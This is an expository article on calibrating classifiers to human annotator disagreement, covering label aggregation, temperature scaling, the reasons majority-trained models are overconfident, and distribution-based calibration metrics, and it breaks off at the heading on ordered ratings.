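# Calibrating models to human disagreement: changing the training labels or correcting the model afterwards

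## Human judgements, aggregated labels and calibration

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes and gives each class a probability. Most text and image classifiers learn from examples that people, called annotators, have labelled. A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% are correct. This definition works well when every example has one correct answer, but many tasks have no such answer. People differ on how severe an insult is, whether a chatbot's reply is unsafe, and whether one sentence follows from another. For these tasks, calibration can instead mean that the model's probabilities match the share of people who choose each label. Models trained in the usual way tend to be far too certain. To correct this, researchers have proposed either changing the training labels or adjusting the model's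 probabilities after training.

### One item and 100 annotators

In natural language inference, an annotator reads a context and a statement and picks one of three labels: entailment if the statement is definitely correct given the context, contradiction if it is definitely incorrect, and neutral if it is neither. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, gives a typical result in which 62 of 100 annotators choose entailment, 25 choose neutral and 13 choose contradiction. These proportions are the item's human label distribution, also called a soft label.

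Some of the 38 people in the minority may have misread the sentence. In *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) classes such misreadings as errors and calls the remaining, plausible differences human label variation. These differences arise because the item is ambiguous, the annotator is unsure, or more than one answer is correct. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right.

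*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) includes an item whose context describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and whose statement has the person falling to safety with the parachute. Fifty annotators chose entailment and fifty chose neutral, and it is hard to call either half wrong. To see how well people as a group predict such splits, the researchers had a separate group of annotators give another 100 labels to each of 200 items from every part of their data. On average, the distance between the two groups' label distributions was less than a third of the distance between the human distributions and the output of any model in the study. The splits are therefore largely repeatable, and a model could in principle learn them.

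### How the split disappears

Before training, developers usually replace the distribution of human judgements with a single aggregated label. Plank (2022) called aggregation the most widely adopted way of dealing with variation. Aggregation has three common forms.

Majority vote keeps the label that most annotators chose. The item above becomes "entailment", just like an item on which all 100 people agreed. Most datasets have far fewer annotators per item, and majority vote discards at least as much information about disagreement there. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied Instagram comments that five people had each graded for the severity of cyberbullying. Under majority vote, a comment with three votes for "moderate" and two for "severe" counts the same as one with five votes for "moderate". Only 4.1% of the 9,553 comments in their main set were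 unanimous. A small panel can also produce the wrong majority label. For one item in Nie and colleagues' data, annotators judged whether a description of a woman on a bench wearing headphones entails that she is listening to music. The original five annotators split three to two for entailment, but 93 of the 100 later annotators chose neutral.

Ratings are usually aggregated by averaging. *How should we aggregate ratings?* (2024) traces the equal-weights average back to Rensis Likert's 1932 work on attitude scales. Suppose that 100 people rate a comment's offensiveness from 1 to 3, and 62 choose 1, 25 choose 2 and 13 choose 3. The mean is 1.51. A comment that 49 people rate 1 and 51 people rate 2 has the same mean, though nobody found it very offensive. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) records two standard objections to averaging, that it homogenises diverse opinions and that it treats the steps of a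 scale as equal distances when only their order is known. The first objection is strongest when ratings cluster at both ends of the scale. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) describes such two-peaked ratings of offensiveness, including a case of political satire where annotators weigh offensive words against the writer's intent differently. An average places that comment in the middle of the scale, where few or none of its raters put it.

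A yes/no cut-off reduces a share of votes to a single yes or no. The Jigsaw Unintended Bias dataset, a collection of about two million online comments, stores the fraction of raters who found each comment toxic. *Which one is more toxic?* (2022) explains that the dataset's evaluation counts a comment as toxic if that fraction is at least 0.5. Similarly, Bisharat and colleagues' corpus counts a comment as cyberbullying if at least three of five annotators place it above the lowest level. Suppose the 62 / 25 / 13 split represents "not offensive", "mildly offensive" and "very offensive". The 38% who object are less than half, so the comment receives the same "no" as one to which nobody objected.

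Aggregation discards some or all of the annotation structure, which is how the annotators divided and, on a rating scale, the order of the ratings. Majority vote discards both, since the result is the same whether a lone dissenter chose "mild" or "severe". An average uses the order but doesn't preserve how the annotators divided.

### From scores to probabilities

A neural classifier does not compute probabilities directly. It first produces one raw score per class, and these scores are its logits. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes into probabilities:

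$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Suppose that for the item above a model computes logits of 3 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 23.8, so the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The model gives the highest probability to the label that most people picked, but that probability is considerably higher than the share of people who picked it.

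Training consists of adjusting the network's parameters to lower a loss, and for classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy. With a target distribution $q$ and a prediction $p$ it is

$$H(q, p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log p_k$$

If the target is the majority label, $q$ is 1 for entailment and 0 for the other classes, so the sum reduces to $-\log p_{\text{entailment}}$. If the target is the human label distribution, all three classes contribute. The choice of target can change which prediction scores better. Using natural logarithms, the prediction 84 / 11 / 4 has a cross-entropy of 0.17 against the majority label, while a softer prediction of 63 / 23 / 14 has 0.46, which is worse. Against the human label distribution, the sharp prediction scores 1.06 and the soft one 0.91, very nearly the lowest value any prediction could reach on this item. A majority-trained model learns from the first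 target and a distribution-trained model from the second, though their architecture and loss function can be identical.

### Measuring ordinary calibration

The standard modern account of calibration comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its top class. Perfect calibration means that, among all predictions with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. No finite test set contains enough predictions at exactly 0.80 to check this, so one groups predictions of similar confidence into $M$ bins and compares averages. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

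$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. For example, 200 predictions might fall into two bins of 100. If one bin has an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.70, and the other has 0.60 and 0.55, the gaps are 0.20 and 0.05. Each gap has a weight of one half, so the ECE is 0.125, or 12.5%. A prediction counts as correct if it matches a single reference label, usually the majority label. Kohli therefore objects that ECE penalises an honest 62% on the example item as underconfidence.

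Guo and colleagues computed expected calibration error (ECE) with 15 bins and found that recent networks were more accurate than older ones but often worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, ECE was 4.85% for LeNet, an old five-layer network, and 16.53% for a 110-layer ResNet.

### Temperature scaling

As a remedy, Guo and colleagues recommended a form of post-hoc calibration, which adjusts a finished model's probabilities with a small function without changing the model itself. Their function has one parameter, the temperature $T$.

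1. Train the classifier in the usual way and then freeze its parameters.
2. Run it on labelled examples that played no part in training, and record the logits.
3. Find the value of $T$ for which the probabilities $\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$ have the lowest average cross-entropy against those labels.
4. From then on, divide every logit by that $T$ before applying softmax.

At $T = 1$ nothing changes. On the example item, $T = 2$ turns the logits (3, 1, 0) into (1.5, 0.5, 0). Their exponentials are about 4.48, 1.65 and 1, which give probabilities of about 63%, 23% and 14%, within two percentage points of the human split on every label. Higher temperatures flatten the probabilities further, towards one third each, and temperatures below 1 sharpen them towards certainty. Dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest, so the predicted class and the model's accuracy stay the same.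 The example was built so that $T = 2$ would suit it. In practice the same temperature is used for every item, and step 3 determines it from the whole held-out set.

Fitting this single number reduced the 110-layer ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. More flexible corrections did not reliably do better. Matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a full matrix of weights and adds an offset for each class, raised the same network's ECE to 25.49%. With 100 classes, it has over 10,000 parameters and overfits a small calibration set. With three classes, it has only 12 parameters and is much less likely to overfit, but unlike temperature scaling, it can change the predicted class.

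In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace the idea of temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same parameter to test whether yes/no forecasts were calibrated. Guo and colleagues had known of no earlier use of temperature for calibrating probabilistic models. Mattei and Loureiro also show that the average cross-entropy is convex in $1/T$, so a search for the best temperature cannot get stuck in a false minimum. At the best temperature, the cross-entropy on the held-out labels equals the value expected if the model's own probabilities were true. If the model classifies every held-out example correctly, the fit drives $T$ towards zero and makes the model more certain still, which does harm if the perfect score came only from having too few examples. The method is now an option in the widely used software library Scikit-learn.

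Step 3 does not specify which labels to use as the calibration target. The usual choice is one label per item. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, points out that with this target the method assumes a single correct answer, and that its users rarely state the assumption. One can also fit $T$ to human label distributions.

### Datasets with many judgements per item

Testing any of this requires items that many people have labelled, and such data are scarce. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that most annotation tasks use three to five raters. With five raters, each label's share must be a multiple of 20%, so a 62 / 25 / 13 split cannot occur. Three larger collections appear repeatedly in the research.

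ChaosNLI, a dataset by Nie and colleagues, includes 100 judgements for each of 3,113 sentence pairs from two older collections, SNLI and MNLI. The researchers chose pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, so these pairs show much more disagreement than ordinary inference data would. The majority label from the new judgements differed from the original one on about 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs.

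*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) presents CIFAR-10H, a dataset of 511,400 human judgements on 10,000 photographs, about 51 per image. The photographs fall into ten classes, such as cat, deer and truck. They measure only 32 by 32 pixels, and the researchers valued the low resolution because it makes people's answers vary. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about what a blurry picture shows, rather than what something means or whether it is offensive.

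DICES-990 contains 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Aroyo and colleagues collected about 70 ratings per conversation from a pool of 173 raters in India and the United States. The raters answered "No", "Yes" or "Unsure" to questions about possible harms.

### The dispute

There are two ways to correct the model's prediction on the example item. One could train the model on 62 / 25 / 13 from the start, or train it on "entailment" and divide its logits by 2 afterwards. The results would be nearly the same on this item, but the first method needs several judgements for each training item and a new training run, while the second needs a modest held-out set and a fraction of a second of computing.

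Researchers who favour changing the training labels argue that the mismatch begins with those labels. Peterson and colleagues made an early case for this with CIFAR-10H, reporting that networks trained on human distributions were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, compared training on human distributions with training on majority labels drawn from the same annotations of handwritten and synthetic digits, so the top label was identical in both conditions. The human distributions still gave better calibration, particularly on the difficult images.

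Bisharat and colleagues disagree, though they accept that annotators' disagreement is worth preserving. On three datasets, they find that recalibrating a model trained on majority labels achieves most of the improvement, and that training on the label distributions adds a little more. Dogah likewise notes that one can fit a correction to human distributions without changing the model's architecture or training. The two sides disagree about what a majority-trained model still lacks after its overall confidence is corrected, and whether that gap is large enough to justify collecting more labels and retraining.

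## Why models trained on aggregated labels are too certain

Models trained on majority labels are too certain for two main reasons. These labels exaggerate how much people agree, so even a model that fits them perfectly gives the wrong probabilities. Large networks also tend to fit their training labels too closely, which pushes their probabilities further towards 0 and 1.

### What a model learns from majority labels

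Suppose that a large number of comments look the same to a model, and that 70% of people would call each of them offensive. A developer asks a panel of annotators about each comment and keeps only the majority label. Let $\pi$ be the fraction of these comments that end up with the label "offensive". If the model gives each comment a probability $p$ of being offensive, its average cross-entropy is

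$$-\pi \log p - (1-\pi)\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest when $p = \pi$. With unlimited data, the model therefore converges to the probability that a panel's majority says "offensive", rather than to the share of people who would say it. If a share $q$ of people would say it and the panel has an odd number $m$ of independent annotators, that probability is

$$\pi_m(q) = \sum_{k=(m+1)/2}^{m} \binom{m}{k}\, q^k (1-q)^{m-k}$$

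For example, a panel of three produces the label "offensive" if all three annotators say so (probability 0.343) or if exactly two do (probability 0.441), for a total probability of 0.784.

| Annotators per comment | 55% of people say "offensive" | 70% say it | 90% say it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 0.784 | 0.972 |
| 5 | 0.593 | 0.837 | 0.991 |
| 51 | 0.76 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

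Developers usually add annotators to get better labels, but under majority vote each addition makes the training target more extreme.

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) derives this effect for logistic regression, a classifier whose logit is a weighted sum of the input's features. The paper assumes that all annotators share one set of true weights and, in the simplest case, that the features follow a normal distribution. A model fitted to every individual label recovers the true weights. Fitting to majority labels instead multiplies all the true weights by the same factor, which grows in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$ when the number of annotators, $m$, is large. Because the weights keep their relative sizes but are too large, the model chooses the right classes with too much certainty.

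This distortion is fairly regular. For the three shares in the table, a panel of five widens the gap between the two classes' logits by a factor of 1.9 to 2.2, so dividing the logits by about 2 would undo most of it. However, the right divisor can't be determined from majority labels alone. A model could learn a probability of 78.4% from comments that 70% of people find offensive if three annotators judged each one, or from comments that 78.4% find offensive if only one annotator did. Cheng and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the true weights from majority labels unless it is given the panel size and how annotators' answers depend on the input.

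They also tested the theory on 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, each photograph with 39 labels. Using all the labels gave better calibration and accuracy than using the majority label. Results on the small photographs in CIFAR-10H depended on how much people disagreed. On the full dataset they saw little difference, since more than 80% of the images had unanimous labels. On 441 images where at most 90% of annotators agreed, using all the labels again did better.

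Whether 0.837 is too high depends on what the probability is for. It is right for a platform that wants to know how a panel of five would vote. The human label distribution is the right target when the aim is to predict what people would say. But if the question has a true answer that people sometimes miss, a vote share can be too low. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) studied 39 datasets with reference answers and found that vote shares generally understated how likely the most popular answer was to be correct. On 800 pairs of sentences with ten judgements each, treating the vote share as a confidence gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.9%.

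Majority labels also have an advantage when only the chosen class matters. Cheng and colleagues show that if a model makes wrong assumptions about how annotators' answers depend on the input, adding annotators eventually stops improving a classifier fitted to individual labels but continues to improve one fitted to majority labels. Cheng and Duchi (2025), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, find a similar benefit from combining labels in ranking. For three or more items, no convex loss on single pairwise comparisons guarantees the right order even with unlimited data, but a squared loss on combined comparisons does.

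### One random label per item

The table's first row shows that a single label per item does not by itself cause overconfidence. With one annotator per comment, the model converges to 70%, which is correct. The same is true with any number of classes. If a label $y$ comes from one randomly chosen annotator, its expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\log p_y\right] = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log p_k = H(q, p)$$

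The expected cross-entropy against one random annotation equals the cross-entropy against the full human label distribution $q$, so both targets have the same best prediction. The excess certainty comes from aggregating the annotations. For predicting people's labels, one random annotation per item is a better target than the majority label from five annotations, provided there is enough data to average out the noise.

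Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) tested this equivalence in *Same Target, Different Basins* by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10H. For some models, they drew a new label for each image from its human label distribution at the start of every epoch (one pass through the training data). These models had an average cross-entropy of 0.505 against the human distributions, compared with 0.510 for models trained on the full distributions and 0.728 for models trained on majority labels. Expected calibration error (ECE) was about 1.9% for the first two groups and 7.0% for the third. To check whether random labels help merely by adding noise, the researchers also gave each image the distribution of another image. Accuracy fell to 12%, close to chance.

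With only five annotations per image, training on random labels gave a slightly lower cross-entropy (0.560) than training on the five-vote distributions (0.586). Each condition had only five training runs, but the difference was in the same direction in all five.

The result also holds for medical images in which experts outline lesions or the spinal cord. *Label fusion and training methods for reliable representation of inter-rater uncertainty* (2022) reports that models were less overconfident when they learned from randomly chosen experts than when they learned from a consensus. The equivalence also applies to temperature scaling, which uses the same loss. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) fitted a temperature on CIFAR-10H and obtained 3.17 with one random annotation per image, 3.18 with full distributions and 2.03 with majority labels.

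### Averages and cut-offs

Averaging ratings hides disagreement. A regression model that predicts ratings is usually trained to minimise squared error, which is lowest when the model predicts the mean. With unlimited data, it therefore predicts 3 both for a comment that four people rate 1, 1, 5 and 5 on a five-point scale and for one that all four rate 3.

That output is a single number and gives no probability for any rating. A bell curve centered on that number would peak at 3, which nobody chose for the first comment. Predicting the variance as well would distinguish these two comments, but not every pair. For example, the ratings 1, 3, 3, 5 and the ratings 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 both have a mean of 3 and a variance of 2.

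A developer could instead round each average to the nearest point on the scale and train a classifier on the result. Suppose half of all people would rate a certain kind of comment 1 and the other half 5, and each comment has four raters. The raters split evenly 37.5% of the time, which gives a label of 3, and three to one half of the time, which gives a label of 2 or 4. The classifier converges to 37.5% for a rating of 3, 25% each for 2 and 4, and about 6% each for 1 and 5. It places 87.5% of its probability on 2, 3 and 4, ratings that nobody would give. With larger panels, the averages cluster more tightly around 3, and the classifier gives 3 a higher probability.

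A yes/no cut-off at half the votes is a majority vote between two options, so the earlier formula applies. If 38% of people object to a comment and a platform requires three objections out of five votes, the model's estimate converges to 28%. A cut-off also hides how strongly people feel, even if the developer keeps the exact share on each side. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical policies, one on abortion and one on traffic, each with 60% approval. On a finer scale, opinions about abortion might cluster at the extremes and opinions about traffic near the centre.

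Training can ignore the order of the ratings even when every rating is kept. Ordinary cross-entropy does this because it treats ratings as unrelated classes. Suppose that everyone gives the highest of three ratings. One model puts 99% on the middle rating, another puts 99% on the lowest, and both put 0.5% on each of the remaining ratings. Their cross-entropy loss is the same, although the first model's error is smaller. Kagrecha and colleagues use a loss that compares cumulative probabilities, meaning the probability of each rating or lower. This loss is about 2.65 for the first model and 4.95 for the second. Both kinds of loss are lowest at the true distribution, so the choice between them matters mainly when data are limited.

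### Overfitting

With limited data, a large network trains on each item many times and can fit its label individually. When the target is a single label, the loss keeps falling as the probability of that label approaches 1, so once the network classifies an item correctly, it can always reduce the loss further by scaling up its logits. Doubling the earlier example's logits of 3, 1 and 0 raises the top class's probability from 84% to 98% and lowers the loss from 0.17 to 0.02. If the target is instead a human label distribution of 62%, 25% and 13%, the same doubling raises the loss from 1.06 to 1.80.

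Aggregation makes overconfidence worse. When two annotators disagree about an item, no model can agree with both, so making the logits too large increases the loss. Majority vote removes these conflicts, and Cheng and colleagues point out that this can leave the data separable, meaning that some setting of the weights classifies every training item correctly. Logistic regression then has no finite best fit, because scaling up those weights always reduces the loss.

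Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, saw signs of overfitting in small classifiers for sentence pairs, politeness and photographs. The loss on held-out data began to rise earlier in training with majority labels than with human distributions. This comparison changes both the target and the amount of overfitting, so it can't separate their effects. An experiment by Gheibi and Ghazizadeh comes closer to isolating overfitting because it drew all its labels at random from the human distributions, which made them right on average. The cross-entropy against the human distributions was 0.503 when the researchers drew new labels every epoch and 0.669 when they kept each label for 50 epochs, presumably because the network had time to memorise particular draws.

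Memorisation by large networks is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Pavlovic and colleagues found the advantage of human distributions on images of digits in networks they had kept small to limit memorisation.

### Three kinds of error

A model's probabilities can therefore be wrong in three ways. The training target can be wrong, which would distort the probabilities even with unlimited data. The model can fit the labels overconfidently, even when nobody disputes them. It can also have poor separation, which means it fails to tell contested items from clear ones. Suppose people are unanimous on half of the items and split 60/40 on the rest, and a model always picks the most popular label with 80% confidence. This matches the average share of people who chose that label, but it is too low for the unanimous items and too high for the contested ones.

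In principle, a model trained on majority labels could still tell apart items with different levels of agreement, because within each row of the table, a larger share of people always produces a larger probability. But the differences become very hard to learn. With 51 annotators, comments that 70% of people find offensive receive the opposite label only about once in 700 cases, and comments that 90% find offensive practically never do, so the model would have to learn the difference from those rare cases. In a related calculation for logistic regression, Cheng and colleagues find that only items with nearly even splits carry much information after a majority vote. In their simplest case, these items make up about $1/\sqrt{m}$ of the data, where $m$ is the number of annotators per item.

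Researchers often measure separation with the entropy correlation. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and the correlation shows whether the model's predictions are more spread out on the items where people's answers are too. On the sentence pairs of ChaosNLI, Singh and colleagues report a correlation of 0.13 for models trained on majority labels and 0.28 for models trained on the distribution of human answers. On a subset of CIFAR-10H with many difficult images, the figures were 0.35 and 0.49. Training on human distributions improved separation, but it remained weak on ChaosNLI. The earlier *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) reports only a moderate correlation between a majority-trained model's uncertainty and annotators' disagreement, and a higher one for models that predict each annotator's label separately.

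Making every target less certain does not solve this problem. Label smoothing moves a fixed amount of probability from the labelled class to all classes equally. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiments, it lowered the ECE of majority-trained models from 7.0% to 6.0%, but also lowered their entropy correlation from 0.29 to 0.21. Training on human distributions instead raised the correlation to 0.39.

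### Architecture and optimisation as alternative causes

Much research on calibration attributes overconfidence to a network's architecture or training method rather than to the labels, and there is good evidence for this. In Guo and colleagues' study, a 110-layer network was much worse calibrated than a five-layer one trained on the same data, so the labels cannot explain the difference. Tao and colleagues also cite work by Minderer and others in which vision transformers, a newer type of image model, were better calibrated than convolutional networks.

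These comparisons concern overconfident fitting. They cannot show that the training target is wrong if they measure calibration against the same kind of label. For example, if 70% of people would give a comment a certain label, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will choose that label 83.7% of the time, so a model that gives it a probability of 83.7% is perfectly calibrated when the test labels are also majorities of five. *Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration* therefore argues that researchers have neglected the training target as a cause of miscalibration, and proposes training on the distribution of ratings.

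Tao and colleagues' results on ChaosNLI help to show how much each cause contributes. They tested two language models, counting a prediction as correct if it matched the answer of a randomly chosen annotator. ECE was 27.8% for RoBERTa-Large and 36.0% for DeBERTa-v3. Fitting a temperature to majority labels reduced ECE to 10.6% and 11.6%, while fitting it to human distributions reduced ECE to 3.2% and 3.5%. Most of the original error was therefore general overconfidence, which differed between the models, but another seven or eight percentage points depended on the choice of labels. This agrees with Tao and colleagues' proof that majority labels lead to temperatures that are too low.

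Either the labels or the model can cause poor separation between contested and uncontested items. Majority labels discard most of the information about which items are contested, and a better architecture cannot restore it. But training on the distribution of human labels helps only if the network can recognise from the input what makes people disagree.

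## How calibration is measured when annotators disagree

Expected calibration error (ECE) usually treats the majority label as correct, so it penalises a model whose predictions accurately reflect annotators' disagreement. Some researchers therefore compare the model's prediction for each item with the distribution of human labels. Others keep ECE but compare each prediction with a randomly chosen annotator's label. A correction can improve one measure and worsen another.

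### The argument against majority-label ECE

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, require that a classifier count as perfectly calibrated if it predicts exactly the share of people who choose each label. ECE against the majority label fails this requirement. On an item that splits 62 / 25 / 13, an oracle that outputs the human label distribution gives the top label 62%. That label is also the majority label, so the prediction counts as correct. The same happens on every item, so the oracle's accuracy is 100% in every bin, while its confidence is below 100% wherever annotators disagree. ECE counts this difference as underconfidence.

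Because the oracle's confidence never exceeds its accuracy, the gaps cannot cancel. If $h_{ik}$ is the share of annotators who chose label $k$ for item $i$, the oracle's score on $n$ items is

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{oracle}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_k h_{ik}$$

On the roughly 1,500 SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI, Baan and colleagues measured an oracle ECE of 0.25, which means that the majority label received three quarters of the votes on average. RoBERTa, trained in the standard way, had an ECE of 0.14 and so appeared better calibrated than the oracle. It also appeared better calibrated when ECE was computed separately for each class, with 0.10 against the oracle's 0.16. The oracle's ECE would be zero only if it assigned all the probability to one label on every item.

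This argument assumes that the probabilities should describe people. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers also use them to express how likely the model is to be right. If "right" means matching the majority label, an oracle that always matches it should be 100% confident, and ECE correctly treats 62% as too low. The paper considers both uses important but argues that one set of probabilities cannot serve both. If a model gives three labels a third each, a user cannot tell whether people are divided or the model is uncertain. The paper recommends using the probabilities for human variation and estimating the risk of error separately, for example with another model that predicts mistakes.

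### Comparing one item at a time

Baan and colleagues propose three alternatives to ECE. Each compares a different property of the prediction $p_i$ with the human label distribution $h_i$.

- **Class frequency.** The human distribution calibration error is the total variation distance, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_{ik} - h_{ik}|$. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the share of probability that one would have to move between labels to turn one distribution into the other.
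- **Entropy.** The human entropy calibration error is $H(p_i) - H(h_i)$, where $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. A negative value means that the model is more certain than people are. Entropy ignores which label has which probability.
- **Ranking.** The human ranking calibration score is the share of items on which the model puts all the labels in the same order as the votes do. It is stricter than accuracy, which checks only the top label, but it ignores the size of the probabilities.

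They used these measures to examine temperature scaling. They chose $T = 2$ because it gave the lowest ECE on the test items themselves, so the result shows the best the method could do on ECE.

| Measure on ChaosNLI's SNLI pairs | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with $T = 2$ | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Majority-label ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Ranking score (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
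| Average size of entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Average total variation distance | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

ECE fell by almost four fifths, but the distance from people's answers fell by only about 15%. The scaled model's average confidence was within 0.03 of its accuracy of 0.74, so it was also close to an oracle's average confidence, which equals the average majority share of 0.75. Most of the remaining error came from assigning the wrong uncertainty to particular items and labels.

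The item-level results show how this happened. Temperature scaling reduced the number of very large errors, but also the number of nearly perfect predictions. The average entropy error rose from −0.26 to 0.12, so the model went from too certain to too uncertain. It gave noticeable probability to its third-ranked label, whereas the annotators' third most common label rarely received many votes.

To estimate a realistic best score, the researchers drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and treated the share of votes for each label as a prediction. They did this twice and compared how the errors were spread across items. The two human samples had almost identical error distributions, with a divergence of 0.004. RoBERTa's divergence from the first human sample was 0.688 before scaling and 0.611 after. The comparison slightly favors the human samples because their 20 votes are among the 100 used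 to score them, but this advantage is far too small to explain the difference.

### A random annotator as the reference

Tao and colleagues accept the criticism of the majority label but keep ECE. For each test item, they draw one label at random from the human label distribution and count the model's top label as correct if it matches. They compute ECE with 15 bins for each of 100 sets of draws and average the results. They call this true-label ECE. On the 62 / 25 / 13 item, the oracle is correct in 62% of draws, which matches its confidence.

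This measure estimates the overconfidence that a user would notice when comparing predictions with one person's judgement. If a model is calibrated by this measure, a randomly chosen person agrees with 70% of the predictions it makes at 70% confidence. Whether a correction appears to improve calibration can depend on which labels are used as the reference. On simulated data that included a group of items with a 70/30 split, a temperature fitted to majority labels reduced majority-label ECE from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised true-label ECE from 6.26% to 9.64%.

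The random draws also add error. In a bin of 100 items with a confidence of 62%, the accuracy in a single draw typically differs from 62% by about four percentage points, even for the oracle. Averaging many ECE scores does not remove this error, because ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions do not cancel. Averaging the accuracy in each bin over all draws before computing the gap avoids the problem. With many draws, this is the same as replacing accuracy with the average share of people who chose the model's top label.

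True-label ECE gives a single number that is easy to interpret, and with enough test items it needs only one randomly chosen annotation for each. However, it checks only the top label, and errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. The measures of Baan and colleagues avoid both problems and show which predictions are wrong, but they need enough votes on every item to estimate its label distribution.

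Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2024), in *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations*, note that ECE depends on the choice of bins and that collecting 100 labels per item is often too expensive. To check individual items more cheaply, they ask two or three people how likely the statement is to be true, given the context. To compare a model with these ratings, they give entailment a value of 1, neutral 0.2 and contradiction 0, and average these values, weighted by the model's probabilities. A prediction of 62% entailment, 25% neutral and 13% contradiction becomes 0.67. Five models, one of them with an untrained classifier, ranked the same by error on this scale as by error against 100-vote distributions. However, a model can match the ratings and still have the wrong distribution, since a prediction of 59% entailment, 40% neutral and 1% contradiction also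 becomes 0.67.

### Scoring the whole distribution

Tao and colleagues and Kohli also use strictly proper scoring rules. A score is strictly proper if its expected value is best only when the prediction equals the true distribution, so a model cannot gain by overstating or understating its uncertainty. One example is the soft Brier score, the average squared distance between the prediction and the human label distribution:

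$$\mathrm{BS}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{ik} - h_{ik})^2$$

Another is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one item is

$$\mathrm{KL}(h_i \,\|\, p_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} h_{ik} \log \frac{h_{ik}}{p_{ik}}$$

KL divergence equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the human distribution. That entropy does not depend on the model, so KL divergence and cross-entropy rank models identically on the same data. KL divergence is easier to interpret because a perfect match gives zero.

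The table below applies these measures to the item on which annotators split 62 / 25 / 13. The first prediction comes from the logits 3, 1 and 0, and the second from the same logits divided by 2. Lower scores are better, except for the entropy error, which should be as close to zero as possible.

| Measure | Prediction 84 / 11 / 4 | Prediction 63 / 23 / 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between confidence and majority-label accuracy | 0.16 | 0.37 |
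| Total variation distance | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Entropy error (natural logarithms) | −0.38 | 0.00 |
| Soft Brier score | 0.076 | 0.001 |
| KL divergence | 0.152 | 0.001 |

Only the comparison with the majority label favours the sharper prediction.

The soft Brier score and KL divergence can also rank predictions differently. For the same item, a prediction of 70 / 29.9 / 0.1 has a better soft Brier score than a prediction of 84 / 11 / 4 (0.025 against 0.076) but a much worse KL divergence (0.51 against 0.152). The first prediction is closer to the human shares overall, but it gives almost no probability to a label that 13% of people chose. KL divergence grows without limit as such a probability approaches zero, while the soft Brier score cannot exceed 2.

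Kohli adds a version of ECE that covers every class, called distributional ECE. For each class $k$, it groups items by the probability that the model gives to that class. It then compares the average prediction $\bar p_{jk}$ in each bin $j$ with the average human share $\bar h_{jk}$:

$$\text{Dist-ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j} \frac{n_{jk}}{n}\,\bigl|\bar p_{jk} - \bar h_{jk}\bigr|$$

Here $n_{jk}$ is the number of items in the bin. The oracle scores zero, and the calculation needs no random draws. Like other versions of ECE, this version still averages over the items in each bin.

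### Ordered ratings

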